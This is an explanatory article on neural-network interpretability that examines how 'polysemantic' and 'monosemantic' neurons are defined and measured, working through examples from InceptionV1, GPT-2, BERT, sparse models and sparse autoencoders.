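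A single generated image can mislead because the program may find one trigger and miss the others. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had the program generate several images together, and added a diversity term to the quantity it was maximising. Each image still had to excite the neuron, but the set scored higher the less alike its images were. They measured resemblance by recording which channels in a layer were active in the same places for each image, then comparing these records between images. If a neuron has one trigger, the set should show variations on it. For 4e:55, the set showed two kinds of animal face as well as car bodies.

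The neuron seems to respond to cats and cars separately, rather than to a subtle property they share. AISafety.info considers whether that property could be sleekness. If it were, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should also activate the neuron and appear among the generated images. According to the site, researchers who ran experiments of this kind found only cats and cars. Olah and colleagues point to the cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in the images. Images generated to activate a sleekness detector would probably not include whiskers.

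The layout of a face is a better candidate for a shared property. The front of a car has two headlights where a face has eyes, and a grille roughly where it has a mouth. But cat legs don't fit this explanation, and a detector for facial layout should also respond to owls and people. So the neuron probably has separate triggers. *What are polysemantic neurons?*, a draft of the AISafety.info article, overstates the evidence by treating the diverse images as showing that there is no underlying similarity. A handful of images can't cover everything that might activate a neuron, and optimizing them to differ can itself add odd details. The published article more cautiously says "as far as anyone can tell".

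On this account, the neuron has three triggers, but they form only two unrelated groups, since cat faces and cat legs are related. The neuron is polysemantic whether it represents two features or three, but the number would matter for measuring how polysemantic it is.

### What "unrelated" could mean

Calling two features unrelated could mean at least three things: that no concept a person can name covers both, that their descriptions are far apart in an embedding space, or that they are statistically independent in the data. In an embedding space, a trained network places texts with similar meanings close together. The table gives the expected result of each test for five imagined neurons.

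| What the neuron responds to | Does a common concept have a name? | Are the descriptions close together? | Do the triggers tend to occur together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs of every breed | Yes, "dog" | Yes | No |
| The word "bank" in both senses | Yes for the word, no for its meanings | Only if the descriptions mention the word | No |
| "Dog" and its French translation, "chien" | Yes | Only if the embedding covers both languages | No |
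| Fruit or firearms, in a network that flags luggage | Only if the rule has a name | No | No |
| A visual pattern that nobody has named | No | Probably not | No |

When people look through a neuron's top images, they seem to test whether the images share a common concept. This test works well on dogs and on translations, but it needs a limit on how general the concept can be, since "physical object" covers both cats and cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples that earlier researchers found in ResNet50, another image classifier. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks share a fairly specific property, since both are dials with marks around the edge, but the birds don't obviously share it. By this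 test, the neuron has two unrelated groups of triggers, though someone who didn't notice the dials would count three.

The word "bank" is a difficult case because it has two unrelated meanings. A neuron that responds to those four letters in any context represents one feature, the presence of the word, but it could also be described as responding to lenders and riversides. Testing the neuron on "lender" and "shore" can help decide between these descriptions. If it responds to neither, the word is the better description, and the word's ambiguity alone doesn't make the neuron polysemantic.

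**Distance between descriptions.** PRISM, the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, turns this idea into a score. For each neuron, it collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by average activation and sorts their embeddings into five clusters. A language model reads the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster and writes a short description of what they have in common. PRISM then embeds the descriptions and computes the cosine similarity of each pair:

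cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The lower the average over all the pairs, the more polysemantic the neuron. OpenAI had labelled one neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles such as "a".

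The score saves people from judging each pair of features by eye. But an average hides how the similarities are distributed, which matters most. Suppose four of a neuron's descriptions are about cats, with a similarity of 0.9 between any two, and the fifth is about cars, with a similarity of 0.2 to each of the others. There are six cat–cat pairs and four cat–car pairs, so the average is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2)/10 = 0.62. A neuron with a single loose theme, whose descriptions all have a similarity of 0.62 to one another, gets the same score.

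Another problem with using five clusters for every neuron is that some descriptions may not match anything the neuron responds to. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* tests this by comparing activations on texts generated to fit a description with activations on control texts. A score of 1 means the activations separate the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, but the average over all five was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for descriptions taken at random from other neurons. The descriptions therefore capture some of what neurons respond to, but weak ones count as much as good ones in the polysemanticity score and could make a neuron appear to have more unrelated features than it does.

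Two features are statistically independent if knowing that one is present doesn't change the probability of the other. Scherlis and colleagues say that "feature" is a somewhat fuzzy concept but that in some cases we "know it when we see it". Their clear case is a neuron that represents a combination of features that are independent and don't interact in the process that generates the data. The German abstract of Plettscher's thesis uses "unabhängige" (independent) where the English has "unrelated".

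Independence works well as a sufficient condition in artificial data, which is how Scherlis and colleagues use it. It works much less well as a general definition. Suppose a set of photographs covers 1,000 equally common categories, with exactly one object in each photograph. The probability of any category is p = 0.001, and no photograph contains two categories. The correlation between any two categories is then

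−p/(1 − p) ≈ −0.001

No two categories in this data are strictly independent, so even cats and cars would count as related. If we ignore correlations that small, cats and cars become unrelated, but so do poodles and terriers, which have exactly the same correlation. Independence therefore can't distinguish the cat-and-car neuron from a dog neuron. It works even less well for translations. Few texts mix French and English, so "chien" is less likely to appear in a text that contains "dog".

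Independence does not always determine which features to count. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and both follow the same bell curve centred on zero, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are also independent. A neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ therefore represents two features if we count x₁ and x₂ as the features, but only one if we count their sum and difference. This ambiguity largely disappears for features that are usually absent and occasionally strong, because their sums and differences are generally not independent. Scherlis and colleagues acknowledge a related choice in their own model. They choose features to match the combinations of inputs that determine the quantity their network learns to compute, so the features are separate partly because of the task.

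The luggage neuron, which responds to both fruit and firearms, shows why the task matters. If the network only has to decide whether to open a suitcase, and the rule is to open it for either, the neuron represents exactly what the task requires. But fruit and firearms have little in common, and a suitcase with one is probably no more likely to contain the other, so the neuron is polysemantic on the tests of distance and independence. On the test of common concepts, the answer depends on whether a word such as "contraband" exists, which seems a poor basis for classifying the neuron.

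### Does "unrelated" only measure our ignorance?

One objection is that features researchers call unrelated may share a connection that the network uses and the researchers missed. For example, the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail beside blur. Before anyone understood this, their top images could have looked like a jumble of birds, portraits and flowers, and a researcher might have called the detectors polysemantic. The researcher would have had to withdraw that label later, even though the network hadn't changed.

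Neurons in language models are especially open to this objection. Black and colleagues describe one in GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to prepositions such as "of" and "in". All three are often followed by a noun or by something that leads up to one. Since the model's task is to predict the next word, the neuron may help to predict nouns, even though the three look unrelated as properties of the text so far. Two of the descriptions of the GPT-2 XL neuron, quantities and indefinite articles, would fit the same explanation, but personal experiences would not. This explanation is only a guess for both neurons. Testing it would require checking whether they raise the probability of nouns and whether other words that precede nouns activate them.

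However, if any common property is enough, the objection applies to every list of triggers, because the items always share a property like "being a cat or a car". To be informative, a proposed property has to add something to the list, for example by being simpler to state or by predicting triggers that nobody has tried yet. Sleekness leads to a wrong prediction about ferrets, while "fine detail beside blur" leads to correct predictions about artificial patterns that contain no birds or flowers. A series of failed predictions is stronger evidence that the triggers have no common property than not knowing of one, which is only weak evidence.

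Researchers can also trace how a network computes the features. Olah and colleagues did this for cars in InceptionV1. One layer has a car neuron that responds to windows at the top of a patch and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors. The network separates out cars before mixing them with dogs, which is evidence that the two features are distinct within the network and not only to human observers. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the mixing could have been hard to avoid if the detection of cars and dogs had been closely intertwined.

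Separate detection followed by merging can't be all that makes a neuron polysemantic, because the dog-head neuron is formed in a similar way and isn't polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing heads along two separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and then combines them in neurons that respond to both.

A more promising approach is to look at how later layers use the features. One could call two features unrelated, for a given network, if later layers have to treat them differently. The network has to give cars and dogs different labels, so later layers must recover which one was present. The direction a dog's head faces makes little difference to naming its breed, so later layers can use the combined neuron as it is. This definition gives sensible answers for dog heads and for the luggage neuron, without anyone having to name a concept.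 However, the classification depends on the task. A neuron that responds to several dog breeds would be polysemantic in a network that must tell the breeds apart and monosemantic in one that only needs to label them all "dog". "Dog" and "chien" would be related for answering a question and unrelated for choosing which language to answer in. Applying the definition also takes far more work than looking at images.

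The objection doesn't arise when researchers choose the features themselves, as Scherlis and colleagues and Plettscher do. For networks trained on real images or text, Black and colleagues sensibly include the word "seemingly" in their definition. Calling a neuron in such a network polysemantic means that a list of separate features predicts its responses better than any single property proposed so far, so a better proposal could change the classification.

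### Triangles, squares and red

Whatever the right test is, polysemantic neurons make a layer harder to read. Plettscher's thesis has a small example. Neuron A fires if an image contains a triangle or anything red, and neuron B fires if it contains a square or anything red. Each neuron is either on (1) or off (0). There are three features, so there are eight possible combinations:

| Triangle | Square | Red | Neuron A | Neuron B |
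|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

If only one neuron fires, we know exactly which features the image contains. If both fire, there are five possibilities. The image may contain something red, with or without either or both shapes, or it may contain a triangle and a square but nothing red. Observing only neuron A leaves more ambiguity, since it fires for six of the eight combinations.

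Plettscher compares this pair with a monosemantic pair, in which one neuron fires for squares and the other for red. He concludes that the monosemantic pair conveys two-dimensional information and the polysemantic pair conveys three-dimensional information. This can't be right as it stands, because two on-off neurons have only four joint states, whatever they respond to, so they can't distinguish the eight combinations of three binary features. The polysemantic pair's activity depends on all three features but doesn't convey all three.

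The amount of information the polysemantic pair conveys depends on how common the features are. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Suppose each feature is present in half of the images, independently of the others. The monosemantic pair then conveys 2 bits, one about squares and one about red. The polysemantic pair conveys only about 1.55 bits, because both neurons fire for five images in eight. But if each feature is present in only 5% of images, the polysemantic pair conveys about 0.82 of the 0.86 bits needed to specify all three features, while the monosemantic pair conveys about 0.57. Triangles and squares then rarely appear together, so when both neurons fire, the image contains something red about 95% of the time. Plettscher's claim is therefore partly true when features are rare, though some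 ambiguity always remains.

Graded activations also help resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a triangle adds 1 to A's activation, a square adds 1 to B's, and red adds 0.5 to both. Red alone then gives (0.5, 0.5), and a triangle with a square gives (1, 1). All eight combinations give different pairs if each feature is either fully present or absent. If features vary in strength, the ambiguity returns, because a faint triangle with a faint square could also give (0.5, 0.5).

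### What a single weight stands for

The same ambiguity affects the connections between neurons. Olah and colleagues describe two connected neurons that each respond to five features. Suppose the weight between them is 0.8. That one weight represents 25 links, because each of the earlier neuron's five features raises the later neuron's total, and the later neuron's activation may represent any of its own five features.

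AISafety.info points out that when two connected neurons each represent five features, a single weight sets the strength of all 25 links between those features. Perhaps training made the weight positive because wheels are evidence for cars. If the earlier neuron also represents cat ears and the later one also represents teapots, the same weight makes cat ears evidence for teapots. Halving the weight would weaken all 25 links together. Ten monosemantic neurons, five in each layer, would have 25 weights between the layers, so training could adjust each link separately. Someone who sees only the weight's value, such as 0.8, can't tell which of the 25 links the network relies on and which are side effects.

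The network can limit the damage by combining several neurons. Black and colleagues describe a neuron A that represents cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and a neuron B that represents dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose that both are on-off neurons and that a later car neuron computes

a = ReLU(A + B − 1.5)

A wheel turns on both A and B, which gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A cat ear turns on only A, which gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and ReLU turns this into 0. The car neuron therefore ignores cat ears, even though its positive weight from A, viewed alone, would suggest that it responds to them. The arrangement fails only when one of A's other features appears with one of B's, such as a cat next to a dumbbell, just as a triangle next to a square can be mistaken for red.

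This suggests that the weights might be readable if one looks at groups of neurons instead of single connections. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports success with this approach on several small trained networks. According to the paper, each feature has its own combination of neurons, as the car wheel above has A and B, and individual neurons are polysemantic because these combinations overlap. The paper finds the combinations in the weights, without using activations, and so gives what it describes as complete explanations of how the small networks compute their outputs. The 25 links therefore do not always make weights unreadable, although such combinations are much easier to find in a small network than in one with hundreds of thousands of neurons and no agreed list of features.

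## Monosemantic: one feature, and how to measure the shortfall

A monosemantic neuron represents only one feature. But people who call something "the dog neuron" usually mean both that it responds only to dogs and that it responds whenever there is a dog. A neuron can meet either condition without the other, and published definitions rarely specify which they require. Gurnee and colleagues define a monosemantic neuron as one that activates for exactly one feature, which seems to require only the first condition. Jermyn and colleagues write that monosemantic neurons "correspond to" natural features, which could mean either condition or both.

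### Specificity and sensitivity

Let a neuron's specificity for a feature be the share of its activity that occurs when the feature is present, and let its sensitivity be the share of the feature's occurrences that activate the neuron. Suppose 100 photographs in a set of 1,000 contain a dog, and consider two invented neurons:

| | Dog photographs that activate it | Other photographs that activate it | Specificity for dogs | Sensitivity to dogs |
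|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron C | 20 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100% | 20% |
| Neuron D | 100 of 100 | 300 of 900 | 25% | 100% |

If C is active, the photograph certainly contains a dog. If C is silent, the chance of a dog is still 80 in 980, or about 8%, barely lower than the 10% we would have guessed without looking at the neuron. D's silence rules out a dog, but its activity only raises the chance to 25%.

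Whether specificity or sensitivity matters more depends on the task. Someone trying to work out why a network gave a particular answer can safely read activity in C as "dog". Someone who wants to use a neuron to detect dogs, or to delete it so that the network can no longer recognise them, needs sensitivity, and C would miss four dogs in five. Most researchers who call a neuron monosemantic have tested only its specificity. The images that activate a neuron most can't reveal low sensitivity, because they don't include the dogs it misses.

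In medicine, "specificity" is the share of healthy patients who test negative. This definition is too lenient for rare features. Suppose a feature occurs in one text in 1,000, and a neuron is active on that text and on 1% of the others. The neuron's specificity is 99% by the medical definition, yet about ten of every eleven texts that activate it lack the feature.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) uses a score close to the definition given here. It studies networks whose inputs fall into clusters, and finds that the weights of many neurons line up with a single cluster. The score is the fraction of such a neuron's total "activation energy" that comes from its own cluster, and a substantial share of these neurons score above one half. This score, too, measures only specificity, since a neuron that responded to a tenth of its cluster and to nothing else would get a perfect score. One half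 is also a lenient threshold, because almost half of a neuron's energy could still come from outside its cluster.

### How wide is one feature?

Both quantities depend on how broadly one describes the feature. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 photographs show animals, 100 of those show dogs, and 20 of the dogs are terriers. A hypothetical neuron responds to all 20 terriers, 40 other dogs and nothing else.

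| Feature | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 20/60 = 33% | 20/20 = 100% |
| Dog | 60/60 = 100% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Animal | 60/60 = 100% | 60/400 = 15% |

If specificity is all that counts, the neuron is monosemantic for "dog" and for "animal", but not for "terrier". Widening a description can never lower specificity, and every neuron in an image classifier is perfectly specific for "picture". A definition that required only specificity would therefore need a separate rule against very broad features. Requiring sensitivity as well provides that rule, because this neuron is silent on 94% of pictures and so has a sensitivity of only 6% for "picture". The harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, which is high only when both are high, is 0.50 for "terrier", 0.75 for "dog" and 0.26 for "animal".

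This doesn't fully settle the matter, because nobody has to weigh the two equally, and another description, such as "small dog", might do better than any of these. It is also unclear how good the best description has to be. If "dog" is the best description, one could say that the neuron is monosemantic but doesn't respond to many dogs, or that it represents about a dozen breeds.

Words raise the same issue, since a neuron for the word "bank" has at least two features if each meaning counts as one. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish the senses of a word, in models including GPT-2 and BERT, and found that they made up at most 1.8% of the neurons in any layer. But it used a strict cutoff, counting a neuron only if an index based on Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread) exceeded 2. A value of 0.8 is usually considered a large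 effect, so many more neurons may moderately prefer one sense. Still, a researcher who treats each sense as a separate feature is likely to find polysemantic neurons almost everywhere, and some of them will simply be neurons for a word.

### Strong and weak activations

A neuron's strongest activations may share one meaning even if its weak ones do not. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 9 on each of ten passages about contract law, and an activation of 1 on each of 900 passages that have nothing in common. Its top ten examples are all about contract law, so it looks perfectly specific. But those ten are only about 1% of the passages that activate it. They account for 9% of its total activation (90 of 990), or 47% if we square the activations before adding them (810 of 1,710).

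All of these numbers are correct, and which one to use depends on what later layers do with the weak activations. If every later neuron has a threshold that an input of 1 can't reach, the weak activations have no effect, and it is fair to call this a contract-law neuron. Otherwise, on most inputs that activate the neuron, it adds a small contribution unrelated to law. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, point out that an earlier attempt to make neurons less active on average had this problem. Lower activations can hide a neuron's other meanings without removing them.

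The strength of an activation can carry information. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In one model, a channel that carries information between layers is more active the more deeply nested a list is. "Depth of nesting" describes the channel's whole range better than "nested list", the label its strongest activations alone might suggest. The model computes the depth by averaging over all the preceding text, so a long list dilutes the signal. One would not learn this from the channel's top examples. Gao and colleagues used the dilution to make the model close a long nested list as if it were a flat one.

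### Coherent examples from random directions

The usual evidence that a neuron is monosemantic is that its top examples have something in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how strong this evidence is in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model whose final layer turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They then made sets of ten sentences that either scored highest on one of the 768 coordinates, lay furthest along a random direction, or were picked at random. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

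| Set of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on one coordinate | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Picked at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

There are too few sets for the difference between 80% and 82% to matter, but both are far above the 14% for random sentences. Directions nobody had trained to mean anything looked about as meaningful as the model's own coordinates.

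The patterns also differed between collections. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. On average, each coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

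Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by BERT's placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. The pattern in a top-ten set may reflect only which cluster lies furthest in that direction.

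Some coordinates do keep a meaning from one collection to another, though much less often than the top examples suggest. For 23% to 30% of pairs of a coordinate and a word, depending on the collection, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the coordinate increased. For about 6% of pairs, the trend had the same direction in both the novels and one set of Wikipedia passages, compared with about 3% expected if the trends in the two collections were unrelated.

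These coordinates are mixtures of many neurons' outputs, not neurons in the sense used here, so there was less reason to expect them to be special. When Arora and colleagues looked for the units that control subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, they needed about 100 times fewer units if they used the neurons' activations than if they used the same layers' outputs after mixing. Bolukbasi and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out that real neurons are more meaningful than random directions. But it shows that coherent top examples from a single dataset are weak evidence for a neuron's meaning, and that researchers should run the same test on random directions for comparison.

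Gao and colleagues interpreted the neurons in a circuit using examples of one task, then checked whether the interpretations also held on all the code the model was trained on. Some of the neurons were exactly monosemantic and others were not.

### Scores for neurons with known features

So far, a neuron either passes or fails. Since nearly every real neuron fails a strict test, it is useful to measure by how much. This is easiest in artificial data, where the researcher knows the full list of features. Jermyn and colleagues switch on one feature at a time at full strength, record the neuron's activation a(Fⱼ) for each feature j, and compute

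r = maxⱼ a(Fⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, a(Fⱼ)))

The numerator is the largest activation any single feature produces, and the denominator is the sum of all positive activations. The tiny constant δ prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to n features scores 1/n. The invented car neuron with four input features has activations of 2 for wheels, 1.5 for windows, 0.05 for sky and 0 for fur, which only suppresses the neuron, so its score is 2/3.55, or about 0.56.

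To include suppression, one can instead divide the largest slope by the sum of the absolute values of all the slopes. For the car neuron this gives 2/(2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.05) = 2/4.55, or about 0.44. Fur accounts for the entire gap between the two scores. The choice of score can matter a lot, as with a neuron in one of Gao and colleagues' models that is positive when a Python string opens with a double quotation mark and negative when it opens with a single one. If those are the only features, the neuron gets a perfect score under Jermyn and colleagues' formula, while the slope-based score would be close to a half if the two effects are about equal. Neither score reflects the most natural description, that the neuron represents one variable, the type of quotation mark.

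Both scores are ratios, so rescaling the neuron's weights doesn't change them, but they depend on the list of features. If we treat wheels and windows as parts of a single feature, "car", then a complete car produces an activation of 3.5, and the neuron's score rises from 0.56 to 3.5/3.55, or about 0.99. Neither score depends on whether features are related, so a good car detector gets a mediocre score when the list contains parts of cars.

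Like Plettscher's use of integrated gradients, Jermyn and colleagues' score tests one feature at a time and so misses combinations. This matters most for a neuron with a negative bias, such as

a = ReLU(2f₁ + 0.3f₂ + 0.3f₃ + 0.3f₄ − 0.3)

Alone, f₁ gives 1.7 and each of the other features gives 0, so the neuron gets a perfect score of 1. Without the bias it would get 2/2.9, or 0.69. But f₂ and f₃ together give 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the neuron can be active when f₁ is absent. The bias also makes it miss f₁ whenever f₁ is weaker than 0.15. The bias therefore makes the neuron more specific but less sensitive, and the score reflects only the gain in specificity. f₁'s share of the slope is 0.69 with or without the bias.

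Jermyn and colleagues' trained networks seem to show the same trade-off. Each network received 512 features compressed into 64 numbers and had to recover them. In one set of runs, each network had 1,024 neurons to do this. The monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases, which probably filter out interference from other features, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. Starting training with strongly negative biases reliably produced mostly monosemantic networks.

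Networks trained at different speeds made equally large errors, but by this score some had far more monosemantic neurons than others. In the most monosemantic network, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one neuron scoring above 0.999, and five had two. That cutoff is so strict that the car neuron would fail it even if wheels and windows were counted as one feature.

Plettscher measures a whole network instead of a single neuron, using the average number of features per neuron. He expected this average to rise after he removed neurons and retrained the network, since fewer neurons would have to represent the same features. The results were inconclusive, and in some cases the average fell. The average also doesn't show how features are distributed across neurons. An average of five could come from a network in which half the neurons represent one feature and half represent nine.

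### The Polysemanticity Index

Real images come without a list of features, so researchers scoring a neuron have to infer its features from what activates it. Gupta and Kumar's Polysemanticity Index does this for channels in image classifiers. It takes the 50 image patches that activate a channel most and turns each into a point using CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a shared space. The index then combines three measurements of these points.

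**Separability.** An algorithm sorts the points into between two and five clusters. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

This is close to 1 if the clusters are tight and far apart. Separability is the average silhouette for the best number of clusters.

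**Label alignment** measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images that the patches came from. It is 0 if cluster and label are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

**Distinctness** measures how clearly a cluster can be named. Gupta and Kumar compare each cluster's average point with 1,602 short texts. The score is the similarity of the best match minus that of the second-best.

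Any of these can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar recompute each one 20 times on scrambled data. They express the real value as a number of standard deviations, z, above the scrambled average, and convert z with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives 0.5 at chance and approaches 1 for large z. The index is the product of the three results. A channel at chance on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125, and a channel two standard deviations above chance on all three gets about 0.68. The multiplication is less strict than the logical "and" they compare it to. If one of the three drops to chance while the others stay at two standard deviations, the index is still 0.39.

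Gupta and Kumar applied the index to ResNet-50. In the last block of layers, a randomly chosen real channel scored higher than a scrambled one 98.7% of the time, according to their results table. Their text gives a much lower figure, which looks like a mistake. One high-scoring channel's patches were split almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage. A channel that responded to dog faces scored lower. Scores were generally higher in the last block than in the one before it, and they conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth.

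There are several reasons to doubt this. Label alignment and distinctness are higher for clusters that match class labels or common names, which one would expect to find in the last layers of a classifier. The highest-scoring channels in the earlier block responded to textures and simple patterns, which are harder to name. A channel there could have two unrelated triggers and still score low because neither has a good label. Distinctness also compares each cluster with texts, not with other clusters, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would both score high on it.

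The calibration of separability has a more basic problem. Gupta and Kumar scramble the points by rotating them all together, which leaves every distance unchanged, and the silhouette depends only on distances. The scrambled data should therefore score the same as the real data, apart from any randomness in the clustering. Yet they report that separability alone perfectly distinguished real from scrambled channels in the last block, which is hard to reconcile with the procedure they describe.

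The ranking of channels is not very stable either. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produced a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.42. Replacing CLIP's text encoder produced distinctness scores that correlated with the originals at 0.21. The index might be useful for finding channels to inspect by hand, but a single channel's score is not very reliable.

### How common monosemantic neurons are

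Researchers have no agreed count of monosemantic neurons in any large network, and the choices above make one hard to produce. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt at a very large scale in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 explain what each neuron responds to, then scored the explanations. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Later researchers cite this work as evidence that most neurons in large models are hard to interpret. However, a low score can result from a poor explanation. Scores improved when GPT-4 revised its explanations after looking for counterexamples, and people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. The paper's credits also mention that explanations tended to be too broad, which is again the problem of grain.

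More recent work suggests that larger models may have more monosemantic neurons, but that these make up a smaller share of the total. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran the same inputs through pairs of separately trained models. They looked for pairs of neurons, one from each model, whose activations matched each other better than they matched any other neuron's, and called these Rosetta neurons. In language models with 40,000 to two million neurons, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with 50 times as many neurons would therefore have 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share would fall by a factor of three to seven. Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the other neurons remained less selective.

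Dravid and colleagues suggest that a network's most useful features have their own neurons, and that these features tend to be the same across separately trained networks. Less useful features share neurons, in combinations that differ from one network to another. This is plausible, but a matching neuron in another model is only indirect evidence of monosemanticity. Two models could learn the same polysemantic neuron, and a neuron with a single rare meaning might have no counterpart in the other model.

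A small circuit of neurons is also weak evidence that each neuron in it is monosemantic. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that strongly influenced its answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Across 50 questions of this kind, turning a single neuron up or down could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. But the group they labelled "Dallas" includes a neuron described as "primarily Houston", and the group that promotes the answer "Austin" includes one for words ending in "un". These neurons evidently help answer the question, though their broader descriptions don't match their roles in it.

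Much higher rates are possible in networks designed for monosemanticity. Korznikov and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories. In their main model, each of the five layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active keep their activations for any given word. To test a neuron, they had a language model describe its strongest examples and then use the description to guess which of 20 new passages activated it. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

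| Network | Neurons per layer | Average accuracy of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, equally good at predicting words | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, equally wide | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Eight active neurons per layer | 8,192 | 0.866 |

They also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons in the sparse model by hand and found a recognisable concept for every one, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Extra width helped the ordinary networks only a little, so most of the improvement comes from the limit on active neurons. In Jermyn and colleagues' artificial task, by contrast, width without that limit was enough for nearly every feature to have its own neuron.

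The accuracy in the table mostly reflects specificity. Suppose a neuron's feature occurs in 1% of passages and the neuron stays silent on half of those. If the ten silent passages are a random sample, there is only about a 5% chance that any of them contains the feature. But some misses are almost certain in this architecture, because it sets a neuron that ranks ninth in its layer to zero even when the neuron's feature is present.

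Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. They measured how mixed each imitating neuron was by checking which sparse neurons tended to be active alongside it, and how strongly. They didn't have to name anything, because the sparse neurons provided a known set of units. It took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80% of that activity. One imitating neuron combined the contexts for body parts, for verbs after "they" and for expressions of time, among others.

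Forcing most weights to zero also helps. In Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and the circuits for simple tasks are about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predict text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that polysemanticity remains, especially in circuits for harder tasks, where a concept is often spread over several units that also do other things. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. All of these sparse models are small, so they show that a language model can have mostly monosemantic neurons, but not that the large models in use do.

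### From neurons to latents

Because neurons in ordinary models are so often polysemantic, many researchers now look for monosemantic units in sparse autoencoders instead. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) is an influential paper on the method. Each unit of a sparse autoencoder, called a latent, has its own learned direction, and its activation determines how much of that direction is added to the autoencoder's output. A latent computes its activation much as a neuron does, so researchers can measure its specificity and sensitivity in the same way.

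How specific a latent is, however, depends partly on how many latents the researcher chooses to include. An autoencoder with a few thousand latents might have one that responds to all dogs, while an autoencoder with a hundred thousand might have separate latents for terriers, poodles and spaniels. Researchers call this feature splitting. Each of these latents can be perfectly monosemantic at its own level of detail, so monosemanticity gives no reason to prefer one autoencoder size to another, and there is no fixed answer to how many features the layer represents.

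Feature absorption is a less orderly version of this. Suppose that every dog adds a direction d to the layer's activations, and that a terrier adds a further direction t. An autoencoder could learn one latent for d and one for t, and use both for terriers. Or it could learn one latent for d + t, and use it alone for terriers and the latent for d only for other dogs. Both options reproduce the activations exactly. If 10% of inputs contain a dog and 2% contain a terrier, the first option uses an average of 0.12 latents per input and the second uses 0.10. Training rewards using fewer latents, so it favours the second.

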